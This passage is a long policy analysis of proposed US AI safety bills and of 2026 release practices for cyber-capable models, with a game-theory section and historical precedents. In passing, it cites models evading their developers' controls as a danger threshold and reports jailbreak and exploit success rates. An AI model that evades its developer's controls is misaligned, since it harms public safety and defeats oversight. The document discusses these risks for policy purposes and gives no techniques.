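| Internal use | Emergency orders can reach it | Approval applies to release | Testing comes before internal use | Covers failures of containment |
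| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive | Mostly overridden |

All four proposals would put the Commerce Department in charge. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three congressional texts and sets no binding federal safety standards. SAFE AI goes furthest. Besides testing models, the government could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

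SAFE AI would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders, so Hugging Face would have had a clearer claim against OpenAI. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, promised "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

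Anthropic's draft would make it hardest for the government to block a model. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge to block the model.

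Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would have to weigh the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model on sale. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim does say that the draft's provisions on company security are better than FRONTIER's. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

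According to PolicyRisk's summary, the July version of FRONTIER had the same two harm figures but let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order without going to court first. Both texts would let the government intervene at a much lower level of harm than the threshold in OpenAI's own framework, which is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer that violated an emergency order would face civil penalties of up to $10 million and possible criminal charges.

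The July bill set a penalty of up to $1 million per day for other violations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A company with $5 billion in revenue that continued one violation for a year would owe up to $365 million, about 7% of its revenue. That is a much stronger deterrent than California's maximum penalty of $1 million.

### An Astra-like model under each text

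Suppose one of the largest American developers has finished a model with results like Astra's and wants to sell a safeguarded version to everyone. With its safeguards off, the model breaks into a hardened browser without help and takes over the Zero Energy network in every run. The safeguarded version completes only 2.4% of the tasks that require an exploit, but 8.5% of jailbreak prompts get past its refusal training.

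Under a disclosure law, the developer publishes these figures and releases the model the same day.

Under Anthropic's draft, it probably does the same. Commerce would struggle to show that the harm is imminent. It can show the judge what the model is able to do, but it can't name an attacker or a date, and the developer can answer with its 2.4%. The size of the possible damage is easier to show, since the NotPetya malware cost companies an estimated $10 billion in 2017. A published, reliable jailbreak would make Commerce's case much stronger, but by then the model would be on sale.

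Under FRONTIER, the developer's private verifier examines the model, but there is no federal standard that the model must meet. The developer can release it unless the Secretary issues an emergency order. The Secretary faces the same problem with imminence, but would issue the order before having to defend it, so an order is more likely than under Anthropic's draft.

Under MONITOR, the developer has to wait for approval. The 8.5% now counts against the developer, because an official who approves the model will have to explain that decision if an attack follows. The regulator might quickly approve the filtered version and limit the full version to vetted defenders, which is roughly what OpenAI did voluntarily.

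Under SAFE AI, government evaluators would have tested the model before the developer's own staff used it. It is the only one of the four proposals that would routinely examine a model at the stage when the summer's break-ins happened. The evaluators might let staff use the model under strict isolation and decide later whether to allow its public release.

If the developer wanted to publish the weights instead, the 2.4% would mean little, because users could remove the safeguards. An emergency order after release could stop American companies from hosting the model, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. Only a check before publication gives much protection for open weights. A US law would also have little power over Moonshot or Z.ai, which can publish their weights from China.

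### Private certifiers and OpenAI's blueprint

FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on private verifiers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article on the June draft that preceded FRONTIER, argues that the government can't run the tests itself because adequate tests don't exist yet, and nobody can say when a model has been tested enough to count as safe. It also argues that a market for licensed verifiers would draw money and talent into the science of testing, which now depends on a few small organizations such as METR and Apollo Research.

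Developers may choose the most lenient verifier. Charlie Bullock of LawAI raised this concern about Anthropic's draft, which doesn't require evaluators to have a licence and lets developers pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. He expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before 2008, when the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings.

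FRONTIER's licences and conflict-of-interest rules should reduce developers' power over verifiers, but a verifier with about five large customers might lose a fifth of its business if one left. Developers would have less power if the regulator assigned verifiers to companies or if a common fund paid the verifiers.

OpenAI's own blueprint for a federal framework includes evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", which would presumably make compliance a condition of selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that these requirements depend on evaluation methods that don't yet exist, so lawmakers would have to create those methods before they could enforce the requirements. That criticism applies at least as strongly to an approval law, because a poor test can then keep a safe model off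 the market.

In early December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Many safety campaigners don't want companies to have much say in such standards. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others in asking the Senate for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. SAFE AI comes closest to meeting these requests, while FRONTIER lacks binding standards set by the government.

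### Objections and replies

**Free speech.** American courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before publication. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the June draft's implications for free expression need closer study, and MONITOR is more open to challenge because it requires approval. Supporters can reply that the law would regulate a tool for breaking into computers, not its developer's speech. That argument is strongest for a hosted service. Publishing weights looks more like publishing a book, so it may be the hardest form of release to restrict constitutionally, even though it most needs a check in advance.

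*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) suggests how Congress could reduce the risk. The Supreme Court held that a state could require approval of films only if the censor went to court promptly and bore the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft would easily satisfy that rule. If courts applied the rule to AI models, MONITOR would need short deadlines and quick access to a judge.

**Capture by large firms.** A rich company can easily afford audits that could put a small one out of business. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics have complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft. FRONTIER's tiers address most of this concern because the heaviest duties fall on about five companies. Large firms could still shape the rules. Hashim sees Anthropic's business interests in its draft, but Anthropic also had an honest reason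 to want a judge involved, since it had lost two models to a government order in June.

A long review, like the 90-day wait in the draft of Trump's order, could use up much of a model's lead over its rivals. A deadline for the regulator helps only if the law also specifies whether missing it counts as approval or refusal.

Congress can also be slow. Most of SAFE AI's measures would start 18 months after it passed, although the emergency power would apply almost at once. If the bill passed in March 2027, most of its rules would begin in September 2028. If open-weight models kept trailing the best models by about five months, as they have recently, they would match the best models of March 2027 more than a year before those rules began.

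One objection is that a Commerce Secretary who can block a model could use that power to punish a company the president dislikes. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic fears rules enforced against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. The reply is that officials already have this power in practice and use it without published criteria. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That would be an improvement if the final law required officials to give written reasons and allowed a real appeal. Otherwise, it would make the same discretion harder to challenge.

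**Loss of ground to China.** An American law might delay American models while Chinese developers carry on. This objection is fairly weak against FRONTIER and MONITOR, because a developer waiting to release one model can keep working on the next. It is much stronger against SAFE AI's limits on the growth of capabilities, which could slow the research itself. Those limits would be easier to defend if China accepted similar ones.

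Until recently, the most effective objection came from supporters of regulation. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The July bill narrowed that provision, and none of the three congressional texts now overrides stronger state laws.

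### Prospects after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse then, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

A Democratic majority isn't enough by itself, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The July version of FRONTIER had several Republican sponsors, including Jay Obernolte of California, who led it with Trahan (LegiScan's *US HB9925*). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

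Other Republicans have supported giving the government an emergency power over AI models. In July, Nathaniel Moran of Texas joined the Democrat Ted Lieu in sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models (Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)).

The administration's Super Intelligence Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Companies that already pay for audits have less reason to oppose a law requiring them, and some may prefer a law that also binds their competitors.

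Incident reporting, outside audits and some emergency power to stop a model have the best chance of becoming law. President Trump's order on model reviews disclaimed any mandatory licence, so a bill like MONITOR would probably need the White House to change its position or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

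## How release practices spread, harden or lapse

No American law required Google to hold back its Gemini 4 Carbon model in October 2026, but the company gave it to selected cyber defenders 13 days before selling it more widely. Anthropic had similarly given defenders Mythos Preview first in April. Such practices spread when companies copy each other, or when governments, customers or staff push several companies the same way. They lapse when following them is worse for a company than breaking them.

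### How one company's choice spreads

In July Google first tried restricted release on a smaller model, offering Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds and patches flaws, only to governments and trusted partners. Paganini (2026), in *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI*, quotes Google as explaining that the technology was dual-use and that defenders should get a head start. Anthropic had used the phrase "head start" in April, when Google was a launch partner in Project Glasswing. In September Google opened its own access scheme, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* also promises partners a "critical head start".

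Fairwind has more than 650 partners, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Applicants must pass a background check, use phishing-resistant logins, keep logs of their use and limit access to their own security teams. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar rules. Once one company has worked out such rules, others can easily copy them, and a security firm that has passed one company's checks already has most of the paperwork for another's.

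Companies can also adopt the same practice independently. OpenAI began vetting security researchers in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes Astra's launch as an echo of Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. A company that restricts a model because of worrying results in its own tests may continue even if others stop, while one that is copying a competitor will probably stop when the competitor does.

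One company's choice can also change what governments ask of the others. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* credits Glasswing with prompting the White House to rethink its policy on AI regulation. On a podcast quoted by AsiaOne, David Sacks gave a less friendly account, saying that Amodei had come to Washington in April, announced that he had built a cyberweapon and "got everyone really worried". Less than three months later, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol.

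OpenAI disliked the request and objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from defenders and foreign partners. But it also said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". A procedure that OpenAI accepted as a one-off could become routine because both sides now know how to run it.

Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains why a voluntary review tends to become compulsory in practice. The government helps choose the trusted partners who get a model early, so taking part gives a developer a commercial advantage. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to ask to find out whether its model is covered. Developers may also cooperate to head off stricter rules. A developer could instead decline the review, betting that the government won't react, and make the framework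 irrelevant, but Reddy thinks this is unlikely after the government's treatment of Anthropic.

This kind of pressure can make companies obey without agreeing. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters in June that almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the action against Fable 5 had a factual basis. A company that considers an order baseless will probably stop obeying it when the government stops enforcing it.

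Businesses want the best model at once, and many don't want a supplier to store what they type into it. Some customers found it hard to accept Anthropic's rule of keeping Mythos-class traffic for 30 days, which helps it spot attacks spread over many requests. In response, Anthropic is keeping the checks but preparing a system that runs them on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that a launch now needs tools that answer customers' concerns as well as a more intelligent model.

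Insurers could put more pressure on developers to restrict releases. Around 2021, after heavy losses from ransomware, cyber insurers made many businesses adopt multi-factor authentication by refusing to cover those that didn't. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover a developer that sold exploit-writing tools to unvetted users. There is little sign of this so far. In late 2025 several American insurers instead sought permission to exclude AI-related losses from their policies, which would leave them little reason to make anyone prevent those losses.

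Staff have more direct power because skilled AI researchers are scarce and can leave. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. The doubts that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI expressed in November 2026 could lead to similar concessions, which the companies could also later withdraw.

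A law would apply even to companies that don't care what their competitors, customers or staff think. It is also easier to pass when the largest companies already do most of what it requires.

### Is there a common practice?

The table compares the main releases of 2026. The third column counts from the first outside access to the model.

| Model | Who got it first | Wait before general release | Stated reason for the limit |
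|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Never released; a filtered successor followed after nine weeks | Head start for defenders, until safeguards were ready |
| GPT-5.5 (spring) | Any customer | None | No general limit; vetted defenders got fewer refusals |
| Fable 5 (June) | Any customer, apart from nearly three weeks offline | None | Filters against cyber and biological misuse |
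| Mythos 5 (June) | Glasswing partners | Still restricted | The same dangers, with some filters lifted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | About 20 customers | 12 days | The US government's request, and uncertainty about how people might use it |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | A limited set of organisations | A few days; strongest cyber functions still held back | "Critical" cyber rating |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (October) | A selection of cyber defenders | 13 days | Head start, and time to refine safeguards |
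| Fable 5.2 (November) | Any customer | None | Filters, as for Fable 5 |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | Vetted defenders and life scientists | Still restricted | The same dangers as Mythos 5 |

Waits for access to a whole model have become much shorter. After the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, no leading American developer voluntarily kept a flagship model from paying customers for more than two weeks. Restrictions on the most dangerous functions have lasted far longer, and Anthropic's have been in place since April.

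Anthropic and OpenAI both sell their best models to the public with filters and reserve the strongest cyber functions for users they have vetted. Google has copied the practice of giving partners early access, but it is less clear what Fairwind partners can do with Carbon that ordinary customers can't.

The companies also disagree on how long to wait. With its guardrails off, Carbon scored 54.8% on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors*), higher than the 42.4% reported for Astra, though the two companies may have run the test differently. Google also had less to lose from a short wait, because its previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, had reached paying users only two weeks before Carbon appeared (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*).

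Whether this practice is a norm depends on what happens to a company that breaks it, and there has been no good test. In the spring, OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to everyone, though it matched the early version of Mythos Preview. OpenAI suffered no obvious penalty, but the practice barely existed then.

Some limits in 2026 had nothing to do with security, and a criminal could get past them by paying. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra, because it wasn't sure it had enough computing capacity. OpenAI limited a very fast version of Sol for the same reason. Carbon's wider release on 10 November reached only people who paid, and consumers needed Google's AI Ultra subscription, which starts at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

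Limited computing capacity may also have contributed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic charged more than twice as much for it as for its successor, so the older model was probably expensive to run, and Anthropic might have struggled to serve everyone. The company gave only security reasons, which were serious enough to justify the decision. But if capacity did contribute, the nine-week wait overstates how long Anthropic would delay a model that was cheaper to run for safety alone.

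### Why two developers release when both would prefer to wait

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model that is good at cyberattacks. Each must decide whether to restrict it or release it to everyone. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each developer, with A's number first.

| | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

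If B restricts, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by restricting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by restricting. A does better by releasing in either case, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both release and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restricted.

Now suppose that a developer that releases its model faces an expected penalty *p*, meaning the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Releasing now pays 4 − *p* if the other developer restricts and 2 − *p* if it releases. Restricting is better in both cases when *p* is greater than 1:

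- 3 > 4 − *p* when *p* > 1
- 1 > 2 − *p* when *p* > 1

A penalty of 20 with a 10% chance of enforcement has an expected value of 2, so both developers restrict. At 4%, it is 0.8 and both release again. The penalty could be a fine, a lost government contract or the resignation of important staff. A moderate penalty that companies expect to face may therefore do more than a severe law that nobody enforces.

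A developer gives up less by restricting a model if it can sell a filtered version, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it from releasing the full one. Suppose selling a filtered version raises a restricting developer's payoff from 3 to 3.8 when its competitor also restricts, and from 1 to 1.8 when its competitor releases. The developer would then gain only 0.2 by releasing the full model, so any expected penalty above 0.2 would stop it. This may be why filtered releases have spread more easily than Anthropic's original decision to withhold a whole model.

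Developers also face each other again every few months, so they can reward restraint. Suppose each restricts its models until the other releases one without restriction, then releases all its later models without restriction too. Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be how much a developer values the next round compared with this one. With the original payoffs and no penalty, always restricting is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). Being the first to stop restricting is worth 4 now and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Restricting is at least as good when *δ* is ½ or more. Two patient companies could therefore keep to the practice without a penalty, but a company that urgently needs money might not.

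A third developer, C, can undo this if the penalty doesn't apply to it. To extend the example, suppose each developer loses 2 points in total if one or more competitors release. C releases because it faces no penalty. If *p* is 1.5, A and B still restrict, because restricting gives them 1 each and releasing would give them 0.5. C gets 4. If no developer faced a penalty, all three would release and get 2 each.

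So the penalty still deters A and B from releasing, but they are now worse off than they would be without it, and attackers can use C's model anyway. A and B have good reason to lobby for the penalty's removal. Their promises to each other no longer help either, because when C releases in every round, A and B each get 1 from mutual restraint and 2 from releasing.

Chinese open-weight developers are the nearest real equivalent of developer C, but their models have recently trailed the leading ones by about five months. During that gap, the two-developer case is a fair description, and penalties or mutual restraint can hold back the leading companies. The developers' payoffs in the example don't include losses to hospitals and waterworks, and a penalty is one way to make developers take them into account.

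### What made earlier restrictions last or fail

In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and spam. But it had little control over who else could build such a model. In August, two graduate students at Brown University built and published their own copy of the largest version. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A related restriction on the next model, GPT-3, lasted much longer. OpenAI never published its weights and instead sold access through a hosted service, which kept some control over misuse and also made money.

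In 2011 two research teams, in the Netherlands and the United States, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Scientists with a legitimate need were meant to get the full papers, but nobody had a workable system for choosing those scientists or keeping the papers secret afterwards. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice after reviewing revised papers, and the journals published them that spring and summer.

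The more lasting result was a US policy requiring reviews of certain dangerous government-funded research. It lasted because the government could withhold funding. AI developers are better placed to restrict access than the flu journals were, since they have ways to vet users and can monitor them on their own servers. But they don't have the kind of power over competitors that the government has over researchers it funds.

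US export controls on encryption lasted through most of the 1990s because they had the force of law. American companies often sold software with strong encryption at home and a deliberately weakened version abroad. Foreign competitors could sell strong encryption to the same overseas customers, and demand for it grew with online shopping. American software companies therefore campaigned against the controls, which cost them sales without keeping the technology from foreigners. The government loosened most of the controls in 2000.

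In 2015 researchers found that the controls had also left a weakness in many modern programs. Attackers could trick the programs into using the old export-grade encryption, which by then was easy to break. Restrictions on AI models could also have lasting side effects, for instance if small utilities get used to weaker defensive tools.

Disclosure deadlines for software flaws are the most successful of the four precedents. Security researchers used to argue about whether to publish a flaw at once or give the manufacturer as long as it wanted. In 2014 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days, began giving manufacturers 90 days before it published a flaw, whether or not a patch was ready. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, and Microsoft complained publicly. Google kept the deadline but added a grace period of up to 14 days for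 patches that were nearly ready. Many others now use 90 days, including Anthropic for the flaws its models find.

The deadline lasted because a researcher can enforce it without anyone's agreement. Manufacturers know the date in advance, and if they miss it, the researcher loses nothing by publishing. The rule also protects manufacturers from researchers who would otherwise publish at once.

The restrictions of 2026 had no fixed end date. In April, Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison that a general release would have to wait for better safeguards. OpenAI waited for officials to approve Sol's wider launch. Google promised Carbon to developers and consumers "as soon as possible", KIberblick reported. With a fixed date, defenders would know how long they had to patch, and competitors would know how long they were expected to wait. But the date could also commit a company to releasing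 a model before its filters worked, and a waterworks, unlike a software company, may miss the date because it has no patch it can safely install.

### Four possible courses

Release practices could develop in at least four ways:

| Course | What it needs | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| A short head start, then general release | Open-weight models that stay months behind, and defenders who patch in that time | Developers announce end dates and remove filters when the head start is over |
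| Permanent tiers | Filters that hold, and vetting that can handle far more people | Old models' dangerous functions stay restricted, and companies accept each other's vetting |
| Legal approval | A statute, or officials who keep using informal power, and enough expert reviewers | Developers wait for a decision before each launch, and the government sometimes refuses |
| Collapse under competition | A capable developer that nobody can penalise, and customers willing to switch to it | Companies weaken their filters or drop vetting because a competitor has done so |

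Carbon's 13-day wait looks like the beginning of a short head start, but the restrictions on dangerous functions have lasted much longer than a short head start would. In November the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on British tests. If Anthropic's only aim were a head start, it could now give ordinary customers roughly the capabilities of Mythos 5, since attackers can get similar help elsewhere. But Fable 5.2, released the same month, still had Anthropic's filters. It may be too early to expect a change, but if the filters are still there in mid-2027, the head start will have become a permanent tier.

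The companies have also invested in application forms, identity checks and separate products, which suits permanent tiers. Toh and Jain want someone other than developers to decide the tiers. They propose open models for learning, supervised access for research and business, and vetted access for the most capable systems. A model's tier would depend on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. It would go into the highest tier that any of these factors indicated, so a developer couldn't get a dangerous model into the open tier by calling it educational.

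They compare three ways of assigning tiers. Developers can assign tiers to their own models, which is fast but lacks independent checks. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which has more authority but is slow and coarse. They prefer the third, in which an independent body certifies each model against published criteria, much as internet engineers agree on technical standards.

Their rule may be stricter than current practice. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so an assessor who doubted Fable's filters could put both in the vetted tier, which would take Anthropic's best product away from the public. An assessor who trusted the filters enough could instead treat Fable as a separate, less capable system.

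Government approval could become a requirement for release through a statute such as the MONITOR Act or through informal pressure that companies stop resisting. The clearest sign of an informal requirement would be developers routinely timing launches around the government's review. If a developer declined the review, launched a very capable model and suffered no consequences, that would be strong evidence against such a requirement.

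A collapse could be hard to recognise at first, because waits of only a few days before public release may mean either that developers have better filters or that they are giving in to competition. The strength of the public version's cyber filters would help to show which. If waits get shorter while the filters stay strong, developers have probably found an easier way to restrict the dangerous functions. If the filters weaken too, the practice is failing. OpenAI's framework has a clause that lets it lower its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor, and its first use of that clause would be an unusually clear warning.

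Anthropic's pause in releasing new frontier models to the public will be an early test of whether such restraint spreads or lapses, because competitors can sell stronger models to its customers in the meantime. If they do, and Anthropic resumes releases before it has the better filters it is waiting for, competition will have ended the pause. If OpenAI or Google also delays a model to improve its filters, without an official asking it to, Anthropic's decision will have started to become a norm.
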